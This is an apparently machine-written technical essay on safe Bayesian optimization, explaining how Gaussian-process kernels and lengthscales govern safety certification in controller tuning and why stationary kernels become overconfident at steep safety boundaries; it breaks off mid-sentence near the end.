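# Stationary kernels, non-stationary safety functions and overconfident deep kernel learning

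## How a Gaussian process judges whether an untried point is safe

Safe learning is a field of machine learning and control engineering that studies systems which improve by trial and error without breaking safety constraints. Experiments on a real robot or chemical plant can improve it considerably, but one bad experiment may wreck it. A safe learning method therefore has to predict before each trial whether the trial will break a constraint, usually from only a handful of earlier measurements. Many methods make this prediction with a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions that gives each untried input a predicted mean and a standard deviation. They run the trial only if the prediction is still safe after they subtract a margin for possible error. Whether that margin is large enough depends on what the user assumed in advance about how quickly the unknown function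 can change.

### Tuning a machine that can crash

Controller tuning is the standard example. A controller is the rule that turns a machine's measurements into commands for its motors, and its gains are the numbers that set how strongly it reacts. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that used Bayesian optimization to tune gains on real hardware. This search method fits a probabilistic model to the trials so far and uses the model to choose the next one. The review's tutorial example is a pole balanced on a moving cart. The algorithm adjusts one gain between −10 and −2, runs the cart for 30 seconds at each setting and scores the result. That version has no safeguard against bad settings, but a real robot needs one. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control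 Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) points out that many of the gains an optimizer might try would make the robot unstable, throw it far past its target or hold a motor at its limit.

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, tackled such a task on a small quadrotor. Two gains governed its horizontal position, one reacting to position error and the other damping the motion. In each trial the quadrotor had five seconds to follow a one-metre jump in its target position. The search range for both gains was −0.6 to 0.1, which deliberately included positive values that were certain to cause a crash. The researchers had no model of the manufacturer's on-board controller. They started from a setting (−0.4 for both gains) at which the quadrotor flew badly but stably, and they ruled out any setting that would perform significantly worse. After 30 trials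 the algorithm had found gains that gave a smooth, fast response, and no trial had fallen below the safety threshold.

An input x, the settings for a trial, is safe when the safety function g(x) is at least zero. Adding a constant to g can shift any other threshold to zero. For a robot near an obstacle, g(x) might be the smallest clearance during a run with settings x, minus the clearance the operator requires. The function g is unknown in advance, and each trial gives a noisy measurement of its value at a single input.

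### Kernels and lengthscales

A Gaussian process (GP) treats the function's values at all inputs as random variables, any finite set of which follows a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The user specifies a mean, usually zero, and a kernel k(x, x'), which gives the strength of the correlation between the values at two inputs before any measurements are made. Because of this correlation, a measurement at one input provides evidence about the value at another.

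Most applications use one of three kernels. *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), the field's standard textbook, gives their formulas. In the table, r is the distance between two inputs, ℓ is the lengthscale, and the prior variance is one. Multiplying a formula by a constant s² changes the prior variance to s².

| Kernel | Formula | Smoothness of the functions | Correlation at r = ℓ, 2ℓ, 3ℓ |
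|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential (also called RBF) | exp(−r² / 2ℓ²) | infinitely differentiable | 0.61, 0.14, 0.01 |
| Matérn 5/2 | (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 r/ℓ) | twice differentiable | 0.52, 0.14, 0.03 |
| Matérn 3/2 | (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ) | once differentiable | 0.48, 0.14, 0.03 |

The lengthscale ℓ is the distance over which function values stay strongly correlated. The textbook's chapter *Regression* describes it as roughly how far one has to move before the function can change significantly. For the squared exponential kernel in one dimension, a random function crosses its mean level going upward once every 2πℓ on average. The lengthscale and the prior standard deviation s together determine how steep a plausible slope can be, because typical slopes are proportional to s/ℓ. For the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues chose the Matérn 3/2 kernel with ℓ = 0.05 for each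 gain because they judged that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 could make performance very different. The search range was therefore fourteen lengthscales wide in each direction.

Choosing among the three kernels partly means judging how smooth the function is. Rasmussen and Williams report that the statistician Michael Stein considers the squared exponential unrealistically smooth for many physical processes and recommends the Matérn family instead. They add that the squared exponential is probably still the most widely used kernel.

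All three are stationary. A stationary kernel depends only on the difference x − x', so shifting both inputs by the same amount leaves their correlation unchanged. This holds even if each input dimension has its own lengthscale. For the quadrotor, this means that changing a gain by 0.05 has the same effect on the correlation in the middle of the well-behaved region as next to the settings where the vehicle loses control. An engineer would probably not expect that of a real machine.

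Here, "non-stationary" always describes a fixed safety function that is flatter in some parts of the input space than in others. The word is also commonly used for a process whose behaviour changes over time, which is a different problem. Stenger and colleagues treat safe optimization and time-varying optimization as separate problem classes, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) likewise lists safety during tuning separately from detecting that a system has changed and retuning it.

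### The prediction and its error band

Suppose an engineer has tested n inputs and recorded the noisy values y. Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between the tested inputs, **k**(x) the list of kernel values between a new input x and each tested one, τ² the variance of the measurement noise and I the identity matrix. Conditioning the GP on the data gives a posterior mean and a posterior variance at x:

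μ(x) = **k**(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ **k**(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the measured values. The variance is the prior variance k(x, x) minus a term for the information the data provide about x. This term is large when x is close to tested inputs, measured in lengthscales, and approaches zero far from them, where the prediction returns to the prior.

After a single noise-free measurement, the mean at x is ρ times the measured value and the standard deviation is s√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between x and the tested input.

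### From prediction to permission

SafeOpt, the algorithm that Berkenkamp and colleagues extended, belongs to a family of methods that turn this prediction into a yes or a no. They compute a lower confidence bound, the posterior mean minus c posterior standard deviations, and certify an input as safe when

μ(x) − c σ(x) ≥ 0.

If there are several safety functions, the point must pass the test for each one. The original algorithm used the bound together with a Lipschitz constant, a fixed upper limit on the slope of the function. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the constant in their practical version because a wrong value makes the method either too conservative or unsafe. In their view, the kernel already encodes the same kind of smoothness assumption and is easier to choose.

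Before any data are collected, the mean is zero and the standard deviation is s, so the bound is negative everywhere and no input qualifies as safe. The method therefore needs at least one input that the user already knows is safe. In robotics, users can often find one through simulation or ordinary engineering knowledge, though that input may perform poorly.

The safe zone grows gradually from that start. Take s = 1 and c = 2, and suppose the known safe setting gives a noise-free reading of 2. The rule then certifies every input whose correlation with the start is at least 0.71. That covers inputs within 0.83 lengthscales under the squared exponential kernel and within 0.62 under the Matérn 3/2 kernel. The next trial must fall inside this zone. If that trial also goes well, the zone extends further. A kernel with twice the lengthscale would have allowed a first step twice as long on the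 same evidence.

SafeOpt picks its trials from the certified inputs that might be the best setting and those near the edge of the certified set that might enlarge it if measured. It tests whichever of these has the widest error band. On the quadrotor, this produced closely spaced trials around the start, then larger steps outward, then fine adjustment near the best gains. The certified set may never reach a safe region on the far side of an unsafe gap, and SafeOpt's guarantee covers only the best setting it can reach by safe steps.

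A theorem gives a value of the multiplier c that keeps the true function inside the band at all inputs and all steps with a chosen probability, provided that the user knows an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm, a measure of its roughness under the kernel. This value can be too cautious for experiments, so Berkenkamp and colleagues used c = 2, noting that a constant roughly limits the chance of failure at each step rather than over the whole run. If the GP is exactly right, an input on the edge of the certified set then has a 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe, and thirty independent trials at such inputs would include at least one failure about half the time. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of a SafeOpt-type method replaced the theoretical multiplier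 with a heuristic, usually 2 or some other constant, and they judge that the theoretical guarantee is lost as a result.

### A surprising measurement does not widen the band

The measured values y appear in the formula for the posterior mean but not in the formula for the variance. As long as the kernel stays fixed, the width of the error band therefore depends only on the kernel, the noise level and where the measurements were taken. This matters a great deal for safety, though *Regression* notes it in passing as a property of the Gaussian distribution.

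In the example above, with a reading of 2 at the start and the squared exponential kernel, the GP predicts 1.76 with a standard deviation of 0.47 at half a lengthscale to the right. The lower bound is 0.82, so the rule permits a trial there. Suppose the trial returns 0.10. That is still safe, but it is three and a half standard deviations below the prediction, and an engineer would suspect that the function changes much faster than the kernel allows.

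The surprising reading changes the GP's mean but not its standard deviation. One lengthscale to the right of the start, the predicted value drops to −1.40, whereas an unsurprising reading of 1.76 would have left it at 1.21. The rule correctly declines to certify that input, but the standard deviation there is 0.30 in both cases. The two readings also imply a steep downward slope from left to right, which a smooth kernel continues in both directions. Half a lengthscale to the left of the start, the predicted value therefore rises from 1.76 to 3.06, again with a standard deviation of 0.30. The reading should have reduced confidence in the model, but it made the rule more likely to certify an untested input.

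### Choosing the lengthscale from data

Measured values can influence the band by one indirect route, which is to re-estimate the kernel itself. The usual criterion is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the GP. Its logarithm has a closed form:

log p(y | X) = −½ yᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ y − ½ log |K + τ²I| − (n/2) log 2π

Here X is the set of tested inputs, and the vertical bars around the matrix denote its determinant. The first term measures how well the kernel fits the data. The determinant term is a complexity penalty on kernels that can produce many different datasets. The last term depends only on the number of measurements. Fitting a kernel means choosing its lengthscale, prior variance and noise level to maximize the sum.

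In the running example, after the surprising reading of 0.10, the data-fit term is −8.3 for the original lengthscale and −3.0 for one half as long, while the determinant term adds 0.8 and 0.2. Without the constant, the totals are −7.5 and −2.8, which clearly favour the shorter lengthscale. If the reading had been the expected 1.76, the totals would have been −1.2 and −2.0, favouring the original. Adopting the shorter lengthscale after the surprise raises the standard deviation at the right-hand input from 0.30 to 0.74. Refitting therefore widens the band, and it does so on both sides of the start because the kernel is stationary.

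Rasmussen's (2022) lecture slides, *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, emphasise that the penalty protects against overfitting. A GP with a very short lengthscale can pass almost exactly through every data point, yet the marginal likelihood does not favour it. *Regression* shows the effects of lengthscales that are too short or too long, using artificial data from a GP with lengthscale 1 and noise standard deviation 0.1. When the lengthscale was fixed at 0.3 and the other parameters were fitted, the noise estimate fell to 0.00005 and the error bars grew rapidly away from the data. When it was fixed at 3, the noise estimate rose to 0.89 and the model fitted the data as a slow trend with a lot of noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true values than for either alternative. Too long a lengthscale is the more worrying error for safety, because the model can treat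 a real, abrupt change in the function as measurement noise.

Berkenkamp and colleagues set the GP's lengthscale, prior variance and noise level in advance, using engineering judgement, and did not refit them during their experiments. Their algorithm uses the current fit to choose its data, and earlier work had found that maximum-likelihood fitting performs poorly on data chosen this way. A refitted GP's confidence band is also not guaranteed to contain the true function. Fixing the values in advance keeps the theory valid as long as the engineering judgement is sound, but the method cannot detect when it isn't.

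### Kernels in current use

Recent work on safe learning still relies largely on the same few kernels. *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tunes the parameters of safety controllers, including one for adaptive cruise control, with Matérn 5/2 GPs for the objective and for each constraint. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) uses the squared exponential kernel to estimate the expected value of a barrier function, a certificate that limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state. This second method has no GP, but it also assumes that similarity depends only on distance.

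Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, compared several kernels and measured how often the true value fell inside the GP's nominal 95 per cent interval. This coverage depended heavily on the kernel. In a simulated process of three connected water tanks, coverage for the second tank was 54.3 per cent with the squared exponential, 99.9 per cent with Matérn 3/2 and 93.6 per cent with Matérn 5/2. On a simpler two-dimensional system, it was 34 per cent with the squared exponential, 27 per cent with Matérn 3/2 and 74.5 per cent with Matérn 5/2, although Matérn 5/2 gave less accurate predictions than the squared exponential.

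The squared exponential kernel was overconfident in that simpler system, with a typical error about five times its predicted standard deviation. The target function was a quadratic with no sudden drops, and a degree-2 polynomial kernel, which is not stationary, fitted it almost perfectly. To correct the overconfidence, Tonini and colleagues propose multiplying the standard deviation by a constant, chosen so that the intervals reach 95 per cent coverage on held-out data. This widens the intervals by the same proportion where the function is flat and where it is steep.

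## One lengthscale for a function that is flat in one place and steep in another

Many safety functions barely change over most of the input space and then fall sharply within a narrow strip, but a stationary kernel has only one lengthscale for both parts. If the lengthscale suits the flat part, the GP is overconfident near the drop (its standard deviation is much smaller than its error). If the lengthscale suits the drop, each trial provides almost no information about settings a short distance away, even where the function is flat. A value in between can cause both problems. A correction factor that widens every interval by the same proportion does not solve these problems.

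### A plateau that ends in a cliff

Suppose a safety function of one variable equals 1 from x = 0 to x = 0.2, falls linearly to −1 at x = 0.25 and stays there. The steep boundary has width w = 0.05, and the function crosses zero at x = 0.225. The user models the function with a GP that has zero prior mean, unit prior variance and the squared exponential kernel, sets the multiplier c to 2, and takes one noise-free reading of 1 at x = 0.

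A short formula gives the distance over which the rule certifies points after a single positive reading y. At distance r the mean is ρy and the standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²), so the lower confidence bound is at least zero when ρ² ≥ c²/(y² + c²). Putting the kernel's formula in place of ρ gives

r ≤ ℓ √ln(1 + y²/c²).

The permitted step is 0.47ℓ for a reading of 1 and only 0.05ℓ for a reading of 0.1. It shrinks as the readings approach the threshold, which protects the user when a function declines gradually. There is no such protection on the plateau, because every reading is 1 until x = 0.2.

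With ℓ = 1, the rule certifies every point up to x = 0.47, and slightly more than half of that stretch is unsafe. At x = 0.3 the GP predicts 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.29, which gives a lower bound of 0.37. The true value is −1, so the prediction is wrong by 6.7 standard deviations. If the GP's assumptions were correct, an error that large would occur less than once in ten billion cases.

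A larger multiplier helps only with the first step. Setting c to 4.4 would end the certified zone at x = 0.225, where the function becomes unsafe. But the next trial could then be at x = 0.2, and it would also return 1. Under such a smooth kernel, two equal readings are strong evidence that the function stays level, so the standard deviation at x = 0.3 would drop from 0.29 to 0.02. The prediction there would be wrong by more than 90 standard deviations, and excluding that point would require a multiplier above 46.

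The alternative is a lengthscale short enough to allow for the cliff. Under this kernel, with unit prior variance, the slope at any point has a prior standard deviation of 1/ℓ. The cliff's slope of −40 is therefore 40 standard deviations when ℓ = 1 but only two when ℓ = 0.05. But with ℓ = 0.05, the first step is about 0.024. Crossing one unit of length takes about 42 steps of that size. A grid with the same spacing has about 75,000 cells in a unit cube, whereas the quadrotor experiment used 30 trials.

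These figures somewhat overstate the burden, because an optimizer does not have to visit every cell and further readings lengthen the step. If each trial is at the edge of the certified zone and returns 1, the first three steps are roughly 0.47ℓ, 0.60ℓ and 0.75ℓ. Measurement noise would slow this growth.

Longer steps also make it easier to overshoot. Suppose ℓ = 0.05, the width of the cliff, and the last two readings on the plateau are 0.024 apart, with the second at x = 0.2. The rule then certifies points up to x = 0.230, where the true value is already −0.2, so even this lengthscale is slightly too long.

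| Lengthscale ℓ | First step | Steps of that size per unit length | Grid cells in three dimensions | What happens at the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 2 | about 10 | the first step can land on an unsafe point |
| 0.15 | 0.071 | 14 | about 2,800 | the third step can land on an unsafe point |
| 0.05 | 0.024 | 42 | about 75,000 | a step can overshoot slightly |

The middle row shows why a compromise lengthscale does not solve the problem. With ℓ = 0.15, the algorithm reads 1 at x = 0.07 and again at x = 0.16, and the rule then certifies points as safe up to x = 0.27, beyond the foot of the cliff. The user accepts fourteen steps per unit length and still crashes. Re-estimating the lengthscale along the way would not help either, because identical readings favour a long one.

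### The cost of a controller near instability

That cliff is artificial, but ordinary control problems produce similar shapes. *On the Design of LQR Kernels for Efficient Controller Learning* (Marco, Hennig and colleagues, 2017) studies one of the simplest. The system has a single state z, its deviation from the target, which follows z(t+1) = a z(t) + b u(t) + noise, where u is the control signal and the noise has variance v. The controller sets u = f z, so the gain f is the only number to tune.

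Each time step multiplies the deviation by a + bf and adds fresh noise. If a + bf lies between −1 and 1, the deviation settles down to a steady variance P, which satisfies P = (a + bf)²P + v. The cost puts a weight q on squared deviation and a weight r on squared control effort. Its long-run average is (q + rf²)P, or

J = v(q + rf²) / (1 − (a + bf)²).

The denominator approaches zero as a + bf approaches 1, so the cost grows without limit. The table gives values for a = 0.9 with all other constants set to 1. The last row is for an operator who tolerates costs up to 10, so the safety function is g = 10 − J.

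| Gain f | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + bf | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Cost J | 1.55 | 1.49 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 10.3 | 51 |
| Safety function g | 8.4 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 4.7 | −0.3 | −41 |

The cost changes by 0.06 between f = −0.7 and f = −0.5, but rises by 45 between f = 0 and f = 0.09, an interval less than half as long. For f ≥ 0.1, the system is unstable and has no steady cost.

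Marco and colleagues fitted a GP to four evaluations of this cost, using the squared exponential kernel with a prior variance of 25 and a lengthscale of 0.4. They report that the kernel could not model a function that is steep around f = −0.1 and rather flat in the centre. They also report that the prediction fell back to the prior mean around f = −1.6, where there were no data, and that the overall fit was poor.

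Before any data, this kernel assigns a standard deviation of 2.4 to the difference in cost between −0.7 and −0.5, roughly forty times the actual change. For the difference between 0 and 0.09, the standard deviation is 1.1, roughly a fortieth of the actual change. With a single variance and lengthscale, the prior is far too pessimistic in the flat region and far too optimistic in the steep one. Raising the prior variance would correct the error in the steep region but worsen the error in the flat region.

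Refitting didn't help much either. In 1,000 simulations with randomly drawn values of a and b, the researchers measured the typical error of the GP's mean over the whole range of gains. After five evaluations, it was 1.83 with a fixed squared exponential kernel and 1.31 with a refitted one. After ten, it was 1.13 and 0.98, compared with 0.20 for the best of the kernels they designed for this cost. These averages exclude runs with errors above 5. The researchers considered only gains that keep the system stable for every a and b in the assumed ranges, and they measured how well the GP fitted the cost, not whether it would have certified an unsafe gain.

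Instability produces such cliffs because small differences in a multiplier compound over time. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give the example of a system that multiplies its deviation by 0.9999 or by 1.0001 at every step. After 100,000 steps, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 in the first case and grows to about 22,000 in the second. They conclude that non-smooth behaviour is most likely in the unsafe part of the input space, which a safe learner must not sample.

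On a real robot the jump may be even more abrupt than the formula suggests. *Classified Regression for Bayesian Optimization* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2019) points out that an unstable controller's cost can be orders of magnitude larger than a stable one's. The operator may also have to press the emergency button early, which leaves too little data to compare with a full run, and sensor readings may be unavailable afterwards. Designers therefore usually discard the measurements and assign a fixed penalty, which they have to choose before they know how bad a stable run can be. A GP fitted to such data has to represent a sudden jump whose height depends on the penalty the designer chose.

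### Other functions with flat and steep parts

Structural and aerospace engineers face the same difficulty. *Learning non-stationary and discontinuous functions using clustering, classification and Gaussian process modelling* (Moustapha and Sudret, 2022) mentions buckling and snap-through, in which a loaded structure suddenly changes shape, and shock waves in compressible flow, all of which violate the usual assumption of smoothness. Moustapha and Sudret treat a function as discontinuous when its output varies extremely between inputs that seem close together, because a finite set of samples cannot distinguish a true jump from a very steep slope. A safe learner with thirty trials cannot distinguish them either.

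The flat part of the function can be the unsafe part. *Funneled Bayesian Optimization for Design, Tuning and Control of Autonomous Systems* (Martinez-Cantin, 2016) describes a two-legged robot that learns to walk as fast as possible. Every walking pattern that makes it fall earns zero or a fixed penalty. If stable patterns are rare, the reward is almost flat except in one small region, where it varies with speed. Martinez-Cantin argues that a GP for this reward needs different lengthscales for the flat and non-flat regions, or a specially designed kernel.

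*Nonstationary Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Booth, Cooper and Gramacy, 2024) surveys the use of GPs as fast substitutes for slow computer simulations. One example is a rocket booster re-entering the atmosphere, whose lift changes abruptly as its speed crosses the sound barrier. A stationary GP cannot reproduce the sharp ridge in lift at that speed. The paper's clearest illustration is the Higdon function, a standard one-dimensional test that varies strongly in its left half and follows a straight line in its right half.

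The training data for this test contained no noise, but the stationary GP still had to estimate a noise level. It oversmoothed the left half of the function, missing real variation, and inflated the variance in the right half, where the function is a straight line and should have been easy to predict. Booth and colleagues also fitted a GP whose noise level could vary with position. Its mean was just as oversmoothed, but its uncertainty in the right half was more appropriate. This suggests that the stationary GP treated some of the variation on the left as noise and applied the same noise level on the right.

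A safety test is especially vulnerable to that mistake, because the standard deviation in the certification rule covers uncertainty about the function but not measurement noise. With enough readings, it becomes small even if the estimated noise level is high. If the GP has fitted a real drop as noise, the drop appears neither in the mean nor in the band that the rule subtracts from it.

### Unsafe certification and needless caution

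A wrong lengthscale can cause two kinds of error. Unsafe certification occurs when the lower confidence bound is at least zero but the true safety function is negative. Needless caution occurs when the rule excludes a safe input that a better kernel would have certified from the same data. A single unsafe certification can destroy a machine, while needless caution wastes time and may prevent the best settings from ever being certified.

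The time this takes depends on the application. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) tune mobile-network antennas using the squared exponential kernel and a safety constraint on coverage. Testing one new antenna configuration can take up to a day. At that rate, 42 steps across a single parameter would take six weeks, while 42 of the quadrotor's five-second trials would take less than four minutes. Castell Blasco and Bouton also warn that a poorly placed start combined with a conservative setting can leave the search stuck in the first safe region.

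*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) measured the effects of a lengthscale that is too long or too short. It tested a version of SafeOpt that used a multiplier from the theory instead of the customary constant, on 100 artificial functions with 10,000 runs of 20 trials each. When the GP's lengthscale was four times too long, the paper reports unsafe trials in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but in only 943 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function. An average cannot exceed the worst case, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, though both are well above the 1 per cent failure probability the researchers had specified. When the lengthscale was a fifth of the correct value, the algorithm's performance suffered more than it had with the long one.

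In the same experiments, the lengthscale appeared to matter more than the kernel family. The researchers generated functions from the Matérn 3/2 kernel and modelled them using the squared exponential kernel with the correct lengthscale. The results were essentially the same as with the matching kernel.

Another part of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* shows how the two errors trade off. The researchers kept the lengthscale correct and varied the assumed upper limit on the function's RKHS norm. A higher limit increases the multiplier, which widens the band everywhere. The last column gives the value of the best setting found, measured from the safety threshold, as a share of the largest value possible.

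| Assumed limit (true norm 10) | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, for the worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |

Almost a third of the runs never started even with exactly the right limit, and more than two thirds never started when the limit was twice as high as necessary. A user who widens the band everywhere to guard against a steep region should expect similar losses, because the band also widens across the whole flat region.

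*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) reports a similar experiment with noise-free readings. SafeOpt made no unsafe trials when the kernel was correct and the assumed norm limit was high enough. With a lengthscale three times too long, more than 30 per cent of its trials were unsafe for a considerable part of the run, although the method aims for none. The share fell as data accumulated, but on hardware an early failure can end the experiment before that happens.

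Both errors can also occur in the same set of tests. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026), SafeOpt sometimes stalled in its initial safe region or failed to reach the best settings. It also crashed, which the paper attributes to GP parameters having to be chosen heuristically in practice. Tokmak and colleagues found the same pattern on simulated robots. SafeOpt frequently broke the constraint when the limit on roughness was low, and a simulated lunar lander crashed. When the limit was high, SafeOpt mostly explored very little or stopped early.

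Their two largest problems, with six and eight parameters, show another drawback of short steps. SafeOpt chooses its trials from a fixed grid of candidate settings. If the nearest grid point lies outside the certified zone, the zone never grows, however many trials the user runs. A step of 0.024 would require about 5.5 billion grid points in six dimensions. On both problems SafeOpt made no noticeable progress, even with the low limit, because the researchers could use only a coarse grid.

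### Few measurements at truly sharp boundaries

Few published experiments count violations at a boundary that is sharp by design. The functions in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* come from stationary kernels, so none of them has systematically flat and steep regions. The constraint in the conformal prediction study is a sum of ten smooth bumps of equal width. The simulated robots of Tokmak and colleagues probably do have sharp boundaries, since a lander either crashes or does not, but the study reports only rewards and violations, not how steep the boundaries are. There is also no common test for comparing methods. Stenger and colleagues call the lack of standard benchmark problems for controller tuning a significant gap, and they have only begun to assemble a suite.

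Experiments on smooth functions show that too long a lengthscale causes violations and too short a one hurts performance, but the evidence for the size of the error at a cliff comes mainly from calculations such as the one for the plateau. That error depends on the cliff's height and width. Cliffs may be harder than the smooth test functions because every reading on a plateau is consistent with the long lengthscale until a trial reaches the cliff. A function that is rough everywhere also varies around the starting point, so a user might notice from the first few readings that the lengthscale is too long.

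## What a steep boundary does to the safety guarantee

The safety theorem for SafeOpt-type algorithms needs an upper limit on the safety function's roughness, and a narrow drop makes that limit very large or even infinite. The usual multiplier, c = 2, needs no such limit, but the resulting band of two standard deviations often misses the true function. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested this multiplier on 100 random functions, none of which had a cliff, using the squared exponential kernel with the correct lengthscale and 10,000 noisy data sets per function. On average, the band missed the function somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with very large differences between functions. Of 10,000 SafeOpt runs on one such function, 2,862 included an unsafe trial.

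### The theorem and its known limit B

Every kernel defines a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a collection of functions built from weighted sums of kernel bumps k(·, xᵢ) and the limits of such sums. A sum with weights αᵢ has the norm

‖g‖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ),

so a single bump of height 1 has norm 1. A steep slope requires large positive and negative bumps that nearly cancel, which makes the norm large.

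The theorem assumes that the safety function g lies in this space and that its norm is at most a known number B. The band then contains g everywhere and after every trial with probability at least 1 − δ. In the version that *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* recommends, the multiplier is

c = B + (R/τ) √( ln det(I + K/τ²) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

R bounds the measurement noise, and the determinant grows as data accumulate. If R = τ and δ = 0.01, the second term is 3.0 before the first reading, so c = 2 would be too small even for a function that is zero everywhere. The bound also assumes a fixed kernel, so a kernel that a neural network learns from the same data needs different bounds.

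A short derivation for noise-free readings shows why B multiplies the standard deviation. In an RKHS, the value g(x) equals the inner product of g with the kernel bump centred at x. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of readings, so it equals the inner product of g with a weighted sum of bumps centred at the tested inputs. The prediction error is therefore the inner product of g with the difference between these two. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it cannot exceed the product of their norms, and the norm of the difference turns out to be exactly the posterior standard deviation:

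|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ‖g‖ σ(x).

The inequality also gives a lower bound on the norm. If a prediction is wrong by 90 standard deviations, as happened beyond the plateau under the long lengthscale, then any function in the space with those values has a norm of at least 90. In a simpler version, which Tokmak and colleagues use in place of SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant, the values of g at two points x and x' can differ by at most ‖g‖ √(2 − 2k(x, x')). Under the squared exponential kernel, a fall of 2 within a twentieth of a lengthscale therefore requires a norm of at least 40.

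Sampling from the GP cannot supply a value for B. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains that a random function drawn from a GP lies outside the RKHS of its own kernel with probability one. The sum of the first m terms of the function's series expansion has an expected squared norm of m, which grows without limit as m increases. Assuming that the function is a typical draw from this prior is therefore different from assuming that its norm is at most B, which is what the theorem requires.

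As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, nobody can currently derive an upper limit on the norm from the prior knowledge engineers usually have either.

### A smooth drop with no finite norm

The function tanh(x/w) is a convenient model of a steep boundary. It rises from −1 to 1 (or falls from 1 to −1, with a minus sign), and most of the change happens within about w of the centre. It lies outside the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel for every lengthscale and every w, even though it is infinitely differentiable, like the functions in that RKHS.

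Every function in the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel extends to an analytic function on the whole complex plane, which is a stronger condition than having derivatives of every order. The function tanh(x/w) has poles at x = ±iπw/2, so it is not in the RKHS. This is true even on a short interval, because an analytic function's values on an interval determine its extension to the complex plane. Shortening the lengthscale doesn't help, because the same condition applies at every lengthscale.

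The same conclusion follows from frequencies. *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (2007) gives the squared norm, up to a constant, as

‖g‖² = ∫ |ĝ(ω)|² / S(ω) dω,

where ĝ is the Fourier transform of g and S is the kernel's spectral density, the amount of variation it expects at each frequency ω. For the squared exponential kernel, S is proportional to exp(−ℓ²ω²/2), so the formula penalizes high frequencies by the enormous factor exp(ℓ²ω²/2). The transform of tanh(x/w) shrinks only like exp(−πwω/2) as ω grows, and the integral diverges.

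Functions without poles can also fail this test. In the notation used here, *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Hà, 2012) shows that a Gaussian bump with lengthscale m belongs to the RKHS of a squared exponential kernel with lengthscale ℓ exactly when m is greater than 0.71ℓ. A user who picks the right kernel family but a lengthscale one and a half times too long may therefore have no valid B.

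For many kernels, functions in the RKHS can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, which is why Tokmak and colleagues call the membership assumption generally unrestrictive. The guarantee still doesn't extend to a function outside the RKHS, because the norms of the approximating functions grow without limit as the approximation improves, and the B that the theorem requires grows with them.

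In *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, Karvonen and Oates (2026) trace a wider problem to the same property, which they call analyticity. An analytic function is determined by its values on any small open region. If it is exactly constant on part of an interval, it is constant on the whole interval, so under this kernel a function cannot be exactly flat and then drop steeply.

The error band reflects this assumption. Karvonen and Oates prove that after n noise-free readings anywhere in an interval of length L, the posterior variance everywhere in that interval is at most

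2 (√2 L/ℓ)²ⁿ / n!.

When the interval is one lengthscale long, ten readings bring the standard deviation below 0.024 and fifteen bring it below 0.0003, even if they are all clustered at one end. A safe learner that has tested only the plateau would therefore assign almost no uncertainty to the far side of the cliff. Re-estimating the lengthscale cannot fix this, because a shorter lengthscale slows the decline equally near the data and far from them. With noisy readings the variance still goes to zero everywhere, but the theorem for that case doesn't give a rate.

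The Matérn kernels do not have this defect. Under a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν (usually 3/2 or 5/2), the standard deviation at a point cannot fall below a constant times the νth power of the distance to the nearest reading. Karvonen and Oates recommend ν = 3/2 or 5/2 as a default for users who have decided on a stationary kernel. They do not debate whether that decision is reasonable, though they say in a footnote that it probably isn't.

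### The norm of a steep drop under a Matérn kernel

*Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) notes that functions in the RKHS of a Matérn kernel need only a finite degree of smoothness. The RKHS therefore contains tanh(x/w) on any bounded interval, with a finite norm whose size depends on w.

In one dimension, the Matérn spectral density falls like ω to the power −(2ν + 1) at high frequencies, so the integral for the squared norm weights those frequencies by ω to the power 2ν + 1. Squeezing a function to a narrower width w moves its variation to frequencies proportional to 1/w. Putting the two together, the norm of a steep drop grows as

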